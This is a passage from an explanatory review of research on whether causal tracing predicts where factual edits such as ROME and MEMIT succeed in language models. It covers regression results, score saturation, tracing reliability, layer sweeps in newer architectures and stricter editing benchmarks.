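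At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with more of their tracing effect at that layer were slightly harder to rewrite there, the opposite of what we would expect if tracing showed where facts are stored. The correlation is statistically significant but weak, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in scores. At most other layers, it was close to zero. The negative correlation is not evidence that edits work better away from where a fact is stored, and Hase and colleagues emphasize the near-zero correlations instead.

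They also fitted regressions to find out how well the layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score. They measured this with R², the share of the variance in the score that a regression accounts for.

| What the regression uses | R² for the rewrite score |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect only | 0.016 |
| Layer only | 0.947 |
| Layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

The regression on the tracing effect alone pools all layers, so it could detect either a tendency for layers with strong tracing to be good places to edit or a tendency for particular facts to be easier to edit where they trace strongly. It showed almost no sign of either. The combined regression treats each layer as its own category and lets the slope of the tracing effect differ from layer to layer. Its improvement over the layer-only regression, which must come from differences between facts edited at the same layer, was 0.1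 percentage points.

The rewrite score runs from 0 to 1. On average, predictions based on the layer missed it by 0.02, while predictions based on the tracing effect missed it by 0.21.

Tracing a fact in GPT-J before editing it would therefore do almost nothing to improve the rewrite score. The evidence is less decisive about where facts are stored, partly because a mean rewrite score of 96% or more leaves little variation between facts for tracing to explain.

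### Objections the researchers tested

One reply is that the facts may be too spread out for the test to work. If each fact is stored across most of the network, any edit will change part of it, and we should expect a weak correlation. Hase and colleagues looked for facts with a narrow tracing peak, meaning that at most three other layers had at least half of the maximum effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified, so by this measure nearly nine in ten had no sharply defined location. For the 74 that did, adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929, so it still explained almost no additional variance.

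Another possible problem is that the tracing measure took the largest effect at any token, whereas ROME always edits at the last subject token. When the researchers measured the tracing effect at that token alone, they found no positive correlation at any layer. They also used the unnormalized quantities from 2022, the probability margin between the two objects and the absolute tracing effect, and found a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6.

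Further checks pointed the same way:

- In GPT-2 XL, the model of the original sweep, Hase and colleagues tested 14 layers and four editing methods. Tracing added at most half a point to the variance explained for ordinary edits.
- On zsRE questions, the layer alone explained 79.5% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score and the tracing effect alone explained 4.2%.
- With representation zeroing, a different localization method, they set MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero and measured how much of the right answer's probability disappeared. This loss was also almost uncorrelated with edit success.
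- Widening the tracing window from five layers to ten, as in the 2022 work, gave nearly identical results, and so did replacing the rewrite score with the other normalized scores.

### Five editing problems

The results of tracing and ordinary editing may not match because the two are different operations. Tracing starts from a noisy subject and recovers the original object, whereas an ordinary edit starts from a clean subject and installs a false object. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing problems, changing the input, the target or the direction of the change to make editing more like tracing.

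They call the ordinary problem error injection. For the Autonomous University of Madrid, it means making "Sweden" more probable.

Tracing reversal changes the edit's target from "Sweden" to whatever the model outputs when noise hides the name of the university. Tracing moves the model from that output to its original answer, and the edit moves it back, so both involve the same pair of answers.

Fact erasure drops the new object and makes "Spain" less probable. The reasoning is that a new fact might be inserted anywhere, but removing an old one should require finding it. For this problem, Hase and colleagues kept only the 489 facts whose original object had a probability of at least 2%, so that there was something to erase.

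Fact amplification makes "Spain" more probable, which is possible because the model often assigns a correct answer a probability well below 1. The target and the direction of change are now the same as in tracing, and only the input differs.

Fact forcing removes that last difference by adding noise to the subject. The edit has to make the model answer "Spain" even though the noise has corrupted the university's name. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that such an edit has little practical use, but they included it because it resembles tracing more closely than the others do.

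They ran each problem with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. With the five-layer versions, they could edit exactly the layers they had restored in tracing. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, the tracing effect explained beyond the choice of layer.

| Problem | Subject | Change sought | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
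|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Raise a false object | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Raise the noisy output | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Lower the original object | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Raise the original object | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Raise the original object | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

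Adding tracing results increased the explained variance in edit success by at most 3.2 percentage points, for fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average across the four new problems. Editing five layers instead of one did little to strengthen the relationship between tracing results and edit success.

Fact erasure counts most against the idea that you should locate a fact before editing it. If tracing identifies where the model stores "Spain", an edit there should be especially good at removing it, but tracing added no more than 0.3 points with any method.

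In the fact-forcing task, facts with larger tracing effects were noticeably easier to force by fine-tuning at many layers. The tracing effect on its own explained about 10% of the variance, compared with 1.6% for ordinary ROME edits, but most of that overlapped with what the choice of layer already explained. Hase and colleagues still concluded that an editor would do better to ignore the trace and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

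"Does Localization Inform Editing?" attributes the relationship to the noisy input, because neither the target nor the direction of the edit seems to matter. Results were similar for error injection, tracing reversal and amplification, which all have different targets, and for erasure and amplification, which push the same probability in opposite directions. But ROME and MEMIT edits used the same noisy input, and tracing added less than one point for them. The noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something about fine-tuning must contribute as well.

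### Why an edit might work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that information about a fact accumulates gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer might override what five or ten other layers contribute, whether earlier or later. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Like the 2022 conjecture about the middle layers, this explanation distinguishes the layers that could store a fact from the layers that do.

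They present it as a hypothesis and point out a difficulty. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so where a fact enters the stream should matter. In support, they cite Zhao and others (2021) as showing that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage to a transformer. Meng and colleagues had cited the same work for nearly the opposite point, that layers can change order with minimal effect. For the work to support both claims, the two papers would need to specify which layers, and how many, can be moved without great damage.

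Later evidence fits the idea that one layer can work for editing many facts. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of three models. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average, measuring the share of the edit target's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly. On CounterFact, the single layer scored 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B, while choosing the best layer for each fact gave 100% in all three.

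The fixed layer did less well on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text. In GPT-2 XL it scored 82.6%, compared with 89.0% for the best layer for each fact, and the gap in Gemma3-12B was similar. Some of this gap is inevitable, because Datta and colleagues picked the best layer for each fact after seeing the results. The right layer could still vary more from fact to fact when the target is longer than a word or two, but the comparison doesn't show that tracing would find it.

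The second explanation is that tracing measures where the model's internal states carry information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing reveals where changing the weights most affects the answer. There is no general reason for the two places to coincide. As a rough comparison, samples taken along a river can show where dye from an upstream spill is, but someone could change the color of the water at the mouth by adding dye at many points, including some where the samples were clean.

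On this view, the 2023 results cast doubt on using editing to confirm conclusions drawn from tracing, but they don't refute the conclusions themselves. Hase and colleagues advise researchers to state precisely which question they are asking before they use one method to check the other.

The two explanations are compatible. The first is a claim about transformers that experiments could test, for instance by measuring what the layers after an edit contribute to the old answer. The second is a point about method and would hold even if the first were wrong.

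### What tracing still shows

Hase and colleagues defend tracing as a way to study how models recall facts. They credit it with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME also works best on average. But they add that a fact-by-fact test would provide stronger evidence about tokens too.

Averaged tracing can also be a useful rough guide to layers. Datta and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL the best fixed layer for getting the edit target right was between 15 and 19 on all five of their datasets, close to the tracing peaks at layers 15 and 17. On zsRE, layers chosen by averaged tracing scored 2 to 6 points higher overall, on a 100-point scale, than randomly chosen layers in all three models. The random baseline was the mean of only three layers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Datta and colleagues' own method, which uses gradients to select layers, did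 better than tracing in all three models.

How closely average edit success matches the average tracing effect depends on the model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer MEMIT edit through each network and compared the two averages at each set of layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace is an unlikely cause of the mismatch in Dream. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying different ones.

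Even the 0.98 for LLaDA does not contradict the 2023 result, because it too compares averages over facts.

The researchers note that CounterFact and zsRE contain short English prompts about a fixed set of relations, and that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. Models larger than GPT-J might not follow the same pattern either. The study tested two localization methods and a few ways of editing MLP layers, so other techniques might give different results. The researchers also think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

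## What a score near its maximum can show about layers

A score is saturated when it is so close to its maximum in every condition that it no longer distinguishes between them. ROME's rewrite score in GPT-J is nearly saturated. Hase and colleagues found a mean above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so the means for those earlier layers differ by less than four points. The choice of layer still explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, but only because the last layer scored lower.

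### Where the 94.7% comes from

Hase and colleagues report the error of each regression along with its R², and those two numbers are enough to work out how much variance there was to explain. The calculation that follows is not in their paper. It starts from the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of how far predictions miss that gives extra weight to large misses:

total variance = RMSE² / (1 − R²)

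The regression on layer has an RMSE of 0.073 and an R² of 0.947, which gives a total variance of about 0.10. The regression on the tracing effect, with an RMSE of 0.315 and an R² of 0.016, gives the same total, as it should. Layer accounts for 94.7% of the total, so the variance between layers is about 0.095 and the variance among facts edited at the same layer is about 0.005.

Now suppose that one of k layers has a mean score d below the others, which are all equal. The variance between layers is then:

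between-layer variance = (1/k)(1 − 1/k) d²

The study covers eight layers spread through the model, plus ROME's default, layer 6. The gap d between layer 28's mean and the mean of the other layers has to be about 0.93 to produce a between-layer variance of 0.095 if the regression uses eight layers, and about 0.98 if it uses nine. The other layers all have means between 0.96 and 1, so the mean at layer 28 must be between zero and 0.07, which means edits there almost always fail.

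The remaining layers' means all lie between 0.96 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.0004, less than half of one percent of the between-layer total. The 94.7% therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between layer 28, where ROME fails, and the other layers, where it works. Without layer 28, the choice of layer would explain at most about 7% of the variance, assuming the remaining layers had the average within-layer variance.

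Editing the last layer fails because no attention layers remain above it to carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt. Such an edit would fail no matter where the model had stored the fact, so the contrast that produces the 94.7% provides almost no evidence about storage location.

The same arithmetic gives a similar result for zsRE. The total variance is about 0.12, and a single failing layer would have to score 0.94 to 0.99 below the rest to account for the share attributed to layer. Several smaller differences between layers could also produce that share, so it is less clear than for CounterFact that one layer is responsible.

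### Why so little variation was left

The rewrite scores are high partly because ROME optimizes the probability they measure. At each layer, it searches separately for a value vector that makes the edit target probable. As long as enough layers remain above the edit to use the new vector, a high score mostly shows that the search succeeded.

The tuning at layer 6, which capped the rewrite score at 99%, also pushed the scores near their maximum. Hase and colleagues note that the methods can easily exceed that cap. For ROME, they tried three strengths of the penalty that discourages other changes to the subject and chose the strongest. They then used the layer 6 settings at every layer.

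This was a reasonable way to test editing as people use it, but a poor way to find differences between layers, because a score cannot rank layers when nearly all of them are near the maximum. Stopping the search for the value vector early, so that edits at layer 6 reached a rewrite score of perhaps 60%, would have left room for other layers to score higher or lower.

Saturation also limits what tracing could have added. Once the regression includes the layer, only 5.3% of the variance remains, so no other measurement could have raised R² by more than 5.3 percentage points. That remainder probably comes from a few failed edits. Predictions based on the layer are off by 0.02 on average, but the RMSE is more than three times as large, which happens when most errors are tiny and a few are very large. One complete failure in every 190 edits could produce all of the within-layer variance. To explain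 that variance, the tracing effect would have had to predict which rare edits would fail.

Hase and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each layer. Each correlation depends on the small differences between facts at that layer, not on the failure at layer 28. At layer 6, for example, the mean score is 99%, so the correlation of −0.13 describes how the tracing effect relates to variation within the top few points of the scale.

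### The same edits under other scores

Hase and colleagues repeated the regressions with the normalized paraphrase and neighborhood scores and with an overall score. Their overall score is the arithmetic mean of the other three, whereas Meng and colleagues used the harmonic mean. The table covers ordinary ROME edits on CounterFact. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the variance not explained by the layer is explained by the tracing effect.

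| Score | Explained by layer (%) | Explained by tracing alone (%) | Added by tracing (points) | Share of the remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Normalized paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Normalized neighborhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall | 62.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The claim that layer choice is the dominant factor holds for the rewrite score and, less strongly, for the overall score, but not for the paraphrase or neighborhood scores. Most of the variance in the paraphrase score, and almost all of it in the neighborhood score, is between facts edited at the same layer.

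The failure at the last layer affects more than the rewrite score. An edit that doesn't work on its own prompt is unlikely to work on a rewording of that prompt, so part of the 27.9% must come from layer 28 too. The overall score is the average of three scores, so a drop of 0.93 in the rewrite score lowers it by 0.31 even if the other two stay the same.

The neighborhood result's low R² of 1.1% doesn't show whether the layers have similar averages or whether scores vary so much between facts at each layer that differences between the averages explain little of the total variance.

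### The essence score

A fourth score ranked the layers differently. Meng and colleagues had noticed that changing one property of a subject can distort others, a problem they called essence drift. After an edit to an island's location, for example, a model might start to describe the island as a university campus. None of the three normalized scores would detect this, because they all use the relation that the edit changes.

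Hase and colleagues built a rough measure of essence drift. Before each edit, they had the model write five continuations of a phrase such as "Space Needle is a". These texts tend to mention the subject's main properties. They then measured the model's perplexity on the texts before and after the edit. Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and it rises when the model gives the words a lower probability. The score is:

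essence score = 1 − (rise in perplexity) / 5

A fall in perplexity counts as no change, and any rise of five or more gives a score of zero.

On the essence score, edits at later layers generally did better than edits at earlier ones, mostly the opposite of the trend for the other scores. When Hase and colleagues added this score to the overall average, the differences between layers shrank and the best region moved slightly toward the middle of the model. The layer that appears best for editing therefore depends on which kinds of damage the overall score includes.

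A late edit has fewer layers through which to affect anything, including the model's description of the subject, and an edit that does nothing has a perfect essence score. The result is therefore not evidence that late layers hold facts, and the trend across layers is informative only where the edits also work. Changing the description more is still a real drawback of early edits, especially since ROME already penalizes changes to the continuation of the same phrase.

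### What saturation cannot explain

If saturation were hiding a strong relationship between tracing and editing, that relationship should appear in a score with more room to vary, such as the normalized paraphrase score. The choice of layer leaves 72.1% of that score's variance unexplained, compared with 5.3% for the rewrite score. Tracing explains another 2.4 percentage points, which is 24 times as much as it adds for the rewrite score but only 3.3% of the variance that layer choice leaves unexplained.

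The fairest comparison is the share of the remaining variation that tracing explains, because the rewrite score had so little left to explain. Tracing explains 3.3% of the remainder for the unsaturated score and 1.9% for the rewrite score, which is slightly better, but a researcher would learn almost nothing useful from it in either case. Other editing methods give no better results. Tracing adds 2.3 points to the paraphrase regression with MEMIT and at most 0.2 with constrained fine-tuning.

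The direction of the relationship also counts against saturation as an explanation. An increase in R² shows that tracing helps to predict the score, but not whether facts with stronger tracing effects are easier or harder to edit. Hase and colleagues found that ROME's overall score was somewhat negatively related to the tracing effect at most layers. Removing the ceiling from a score could reveal a hidden positive relationship, but there is no sign of one here.

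The other editing problems also include tests where the layer leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. In tracing reversal, where the edit makes the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject, the layer explains only 29.4% of the variation in ROME's rewrite score. Tracing adds 1.5 points, or about 2% of the remainder. Across all 20 combinations of problem and method, tracing does best in fact forcing with constrained fine-tuning, where it explains about 9% of the remainder. This relationship is detectable, but it appears only when the editor adds the same kind of noise to the subject as tracing does.

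Saturation explains why the layer seemed to matter so much for the rewrite score and why tracing could add so little in absolute terms. It does not explain why tracing failed to predict the paraphrase score. That failure is better evidence for the 2023 conclusion than the headline comparison of 94.7% with 1.6%.

### An unreliable trace would also weaken the correlation

A correlation can be low because either of the two measurements is noisy. So far the discussion has concerned the editing scores, but the tracing effect could be at fault as well. The standard formula for this problem, known as attenuation, is:

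observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of tracing × reliability of the score)

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that reflects real differences between facts; the rest is noise. If two measurements each have a reliability of 0.5 and their true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.25, and the variance explained falls from 25% to about 6%.

A case study from 2026 gives some reason to doubt the reliability of tracing. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a graphical tool for exploring localization and editing methods, and they used it to trace rewordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, the wording of the prompt should make little difference. Their results varied by several layers:

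| Prompt | Layer indicated by tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The Space Needle prompts contain the word "downtown", which the model can associate with "Seattle" without recalling where the tower is. Benz and colleagues converted the model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words, and found "Seattle" among the top ten by layer 2 or 3. In a rewording that put "downtown" earlier in the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared in the top ten at those layers, and the prompt again traced to layer 14. The early match probably came from the association with "downtown", so a trace of such a prompt may mix recall of the fact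 with simpler word associations.

The researchers chose these few prompts by hand, and they say the variation needs deeper study. They also report that the traces tended to fall in a similar region of the model. They conclude that tracing may be unsuitable for finding a single layer, which leaves open whether it can find a broad range of layers.

The problem is also smaller for the 2023 experiment than this case suggests. Benz and colleagues compare the layer where each trace is highest. If a trace is nearly flat between layers 12 and 20, its peak can move from one end of that range to the other while the effect at each layer hardly changes. Hase and colleagues used the size of the effect at a given layer, which may be steadier. Six prompts about two landmarks are also too few to calculate a reliability.

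Noise in the paraphrase score would matter too, because a fact's score depends partly on which two rewordings CounterFact happens to supply.

Tracing explains 3.3% of the remaining variance in the paraphrase score, but measurement noise could make this figure too low. If both measurements had a reliability of 0.5, the true figure would be roughly 13%, which would still leave most of the variation between facts unexplained. Noise of this kind moves a positive correlation toward zero, so it could produce the negative relationships at layer 6 and in the overall score only by chance.

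Tracing every fact with several wordings could settle the question. Comparing the variation within each fact with the variation between facts would measure the reliability of tracing directly. Averaging the traces would also improve the test, since four wordings with independent errors would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8. If the correlation with the paraphrase score stayed close to zero, unreliable tracing would no longer be a plausible explanation.

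### Layer sweeps in other kinds of model

Later researchers have tested edits at different layers of newer models. Their results show where edits stop working more clearly than which of the working layers is special.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that has neither attention nor MLP layers. Each Mamba layer contains one block, in which one path carries information between tokens and another gates that path's output. At every layer, they edited three weight matrices in the block: one that feeds the path between tokens, one that feeds the gate, and one that produces the block's output. They scored the edits on 2,000 CounterFact records with the original pairwise comparisons.

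Edits to all three matrices had high overall scores across a range of early and middle layers, much as in transformers. Paraphrase scores differed within that range. In early layers, edits to the matrix feeding the path between tokens generalized poorly, while edits to the other two could generalize well. For those two, the paraphrase and overall scores both fell after about layer 43.

A separate experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues suggests why. They blocked information from moving from the subject to later tokens, ten layers at a time, and measured the effect on the right answer. Blocking was especially harmful around layers 43 to 48, so the model appears to pass important information about the subject forward there. Editing the subject token after those layers would change little of what is passed on. The upper limit of the sweep is therefore consistent with when the model uses the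 subject's information, and it would be the same whether the model had stored the fact at layer 10 or layer 30.

Tracing was an imperfect guide to which matrix to edit. The gate was a natural candidate because its tracing effects were strongest at the last subject token, as they are for MLP layers in transformers. ROME could insert facts by editing the gate, but its scores dropped suddenly at some middle layers. The output matrix worked best, although its tracing effects were strong at both the subject and the end of the prompt.

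Park and Jo's study of masked diffusion models allows a closer look at saturation. Their efficacy score is stricter than the pairwise one because the generated text must contain the edit target. In three additional models, they applied a four-layer edit at different positions in the early layers and scored it on 100 CounterFact facts. Each cell gives efficacy, then generalization to paraphrases, in percent.

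| Layers edited | LLaDA-1.5 | DiffuLLaMA | DiffuGPT-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 89 / 48 | 93 / 57 | 81 / 41 |
| 2 to 5 | 95 / 57 | 96 / 67 | 81 / 46 |
| 4 to 7 | 95 / 59 | 94 / 58 | 84 / 51 |
| 6 to 9 | 95 / 56 | 91 / 47 | 91 / 52 |
| 8 to 11 | 94 / 53 | 86 / 42 | 89 / 39 |

In LLaDA-1.5, efficacy is 94% or 95% at four of the five positions, and with 100 facts a one-point difference is well within chance. In DiffuLLaMA, efficacy varies by 10 points across the sweep, while generalization varies by 25. An experimenter who looked only at efficacy would conclude that the layer made little difference to DiffuLLaMA.

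The rank correlation between tracing and editing is 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Park and Jo calculated both from efficacy, which stays high across a wide range of layers in Dream. A rank correlation ranks those layers even if their scores barely differ, so saturation could explain part of Dream's low correlation. Repeating the comparison with generalization scores would help show how much. But the wide range also shows that edits to Dream work at layers where tracing gives little reason to expect them to.

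Tracing and editing can also disagree when efficacy is well below its maximum. In DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect was strongest at the first subject token, but edits there had an efficacy of 62%, compared with 91% at the last subject token, a mismatch that saturation cannot explain.

Park and Jo chose their editing layers by combining the ranks for efficacy and generalization. They left out specificity because it tended to be best at layers where the edit had too little effect.

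### The best layer depends on the score

Datta and colleagues compared one fixed layer with the best layer for each fact. They chose the fixed layer by rewrite accuracy, the share of the edit target's tokens that the model predicts correctly. They call this the most important metric in knowledge editing. On CounterFact, rewrite accuracy was at or near its maximum, so the fixed layer was almost guaranteed to score close to the best layer for each fact.

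Their appendices also give the best layer under other scores. Rephrase accuracy applies the same test to a paraphrase. Locality is the share of tokens on unrelated or neighboring prompts for which the edited and unedited models make the same prediction. Portability measures whether the model can answer questions that require one step of reasoning from the edited fact. The table shows the best layer on CounterFact under each score, with the value in parentheses. Layer numbers start at 0.

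| Score | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite accuracy | 18 (98.7%) | 4 (99.95%) | 35 (100%) |
| Rephrase accuracy | 18 (80.3%) | 15 (82.0%) | 40 (93.5%) |
| Locality | 47 (99.7%) | 2 (97.5%) | 0 (93.1%) |
| Portability | 15 (44.5%) | 3 (54.8%) | 0 (43.7%) |

In GPT-2 XL, three of the four scores are best at layers 15 to 18, where average tracing effects also peak. Because two of those three scores are far from their maximum, their agreement is some of the better evidence that the middle layers of that model are a good place to edit. The agreement does not extend to Gemma3-12B, where the best layer ranges from 0 to 40 depending on the score.

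Layer 35 of Gemma3-12B has perfect rewrite accuracy, but this hardly distinguishes it from other layers. When Datta and colleagues chose a layer using a separate tenth of the data, they got layer 8, which is 27 layers earlier and scored 99.4%.

In GPT-2 XL, locality was highest at layer 47, the last layer, on all five datasets. An edit can score well on locality, as on the essence score, by changing very little, so a layer that scores highest only on locality is not a good candidate for either storing or editing a fact.

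A ceiling is less of a problem for portability, because even the best layer never exceeded 67% on any dataset. But the best layer varied by dataset. In GPT-2 XL it was layer 29 on zsRE, 19 on WikiRecent and 1 on WikiCounterfact, although the last two are both built from Wikidata facts. These results are weak evidence for any particular storage location, because the questions differ between datasets and a best layer alone does not show how far behind the others are. They do show that a layer chosen for its rewrite accuracy may not be the best one to edit if the model needs to reason with the new fact.

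The comparison with randomly chosen layers on zsRE shows most directly that a score near its maximum can hide differences between layers. In LLaMA2-7B, the layer that Datta and colleagues selected by averaged tracing had a rewrite accuracy of 95.9%, and random layers averaged 95.8%, so tracing offered almost no advantage by that score. On rephrase accuracy, the traced layer led by 7.4 points, with 88.6% against 81.2% for the random layers.

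In Gemma3-12B, however, the traced layer did worse than random layers on rephrase accuracy (70.4% against 76.9%). It did better on rewrite accuracy and much better on locality. An unsaturated score can show an advantage for tracing in one model and a disadvantage in another, but neither difference is precise here because the random baseline is so small.

Developers still rely on averaged tracing. *Moir* (2026), an editing method for recent models, traces each model and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest combined effect. In Qwen3-8B, the effect peaked at layer 14 but was strong from layer 8 to layer 17. In OLMo2-7B, it was spread across layers 8 to 14 and peaked at layer 11. Choosing a block of six layers within such broad regions identifies a storage location much less specifically than naming a single layer would.

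*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers in a version of Gemma3 that handles images and text. One always edits the last three layers, one uses causal tracing, and one selects layers separately for each input. Reliability, the score for the edit itself, was between 94.8% and 96.0% for all three, and locality was between 95.9% and 96.8%. Scores differed more on a more demanding test of generalization, with 70.9% for the last three layers, 75.0% for tracing and 76.3% for selection by input. Selection by input scored 1.2 points higher than tracing on that test but 2.2 points lower on the ordinary generalization test.

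## Stricter tests of the edit and its side effects, from 2023 on

Scores near their maximum can hide differences between editing methods as well as between layers. From 2023 on, several research groups built tests that edited models fail more often. Some check for a wider range of side effects, and others apply stricter criteria to the edit itself.

### Side effects when a prompt mentions the edited subject

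The neighborhood prompts in CounterFact never mention the edited subject, so they miss side effects that appear when a prompt does mention it. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such effects in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before the unrelated words "Obama was born in", the edited model continued with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. The researchers call this the problem of "loud facts".

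The 2022 neighborhood score would not detect either effect, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, a harder version of the dataset that puts the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, one CounterFact record changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. In CounterFact+, one of that record's neighborhood prompts becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct answer is still French.

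They also added a measure that covers every possible next word, the neighborhood KL divergence:

NKL = Σ_w P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )

P(w) is the probability that the unedited model gives to the next word w, and P*(w) is the probability after the edit. The result is zero if the edit leaves the distribution unchanged, and any shift in probability raises it above zero, whether the word is "Paris", "Rome" or "Vatican". The measure therefore also covers the original object, which the normalized neighborhood score of 2023 leaves out.

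The table shows the neighborhood scores for GPT-J, in percent.

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT is the most specific of the three methods, and ROME ties with constrained fine-tuning. On the harder prompts of CounterFact+, constrained fine-tuning leads MEMIT by 14 points and ROME by 21. In GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2022 layer sweep, ROME's specificity score falls from 76 on CounterFact to 14 on CounterFact+. Although the CounterFact+ prompts ask about other subjects, the edited model rates the edit target as more probable than the original object by an average of 38 percentage points.

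The unedited model also drops by 20 points, so editing doesn't cause all of the difficulty. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, a tendency to repeat words from the recent text, since the added sentence usually ends with the edit target. We can account for this by comparing each edited model with the unedited one on the same prompts. ROME scores 4 points below the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 points below it on CounterFact+. For MEMIT, the gaps are 1 and 23 points. Recency bias could explain the larger gaps on CounterFact+ only if editing made the model more prone to it, which would itself be a side effect.

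ROME's formula may explain the loss, although the experiment did not test this explanation. The update has its full effect when the edited subject's key occurs and little effect on unrelated keys. The added sentence produces that key, which an ordinary neighborhood prompt never does, and so puts the inserted value vector into the residual stream. The editor optimized this vector to make "Rome" likely, and attention can then carry it into a sentence about another subject. If this is right, the fault is in the vector and could appear at many layers.

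Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues point out that edits made by constrained fine-tuning carry over poorly to new wordings. This may explain part of the method's advantage, since such edits also tend to affect other sentences less.

Divergence follows a similar pattern. From CounterFact to CounterFact+, it increases by a factor of about 5 for ROME in GPT-J and 11 for MEMIT, but only 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. The reversal is incomplete, because MEMIT still has a slightly lower divergence than constrained fine-tuning on the harder prompts in GPT-2 XL.

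The published divergences are too small to be the sums in the formula. For ROME in GPT-J on CounterFact+, the published value is 0.000018. But the average margin between the two objects was 23 points lower than in the unedited model, and by Pinsker's inequality, a shift that large requires an average divergence of at least 0.026. Averaging over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, instead of summing, would account for the difference. This would divide every value for a model by the same number, so the comparisons between methods would still hold.

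### Letting the model write its own answer

Many evaluations of editing use teacher forcing. The evaluator puts the correct answer after the question and checks whether the model would have predicted each token of that answer. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, each prediction then depends on the supplied answer rather than the model's own output. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model would begin with "Albert" when generating freely. It loses credit for the first word, but it then receives "Wilhelm" as input and may well get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right.

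Yang, Sun and colleagues measured how much this and other conventions raise the scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. They tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, except for one incompatible combination. Each edit started from the original model.

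Average success was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under the scoring researchers normally use for question answering. Success also fell sharply on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

The two kinds of scoring differ in four ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on 3,000 QAEdit questions in Llama-3-8B. The table arranges their results in a sequence, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a side memory and routes questions to it. Scores are percentages.

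| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens supplied, share of tokens matched | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Model writes its own tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 76.5 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 70.0 |
| Answer runs to a natural stopping point | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 4.6 |
| Task instruction precedes the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

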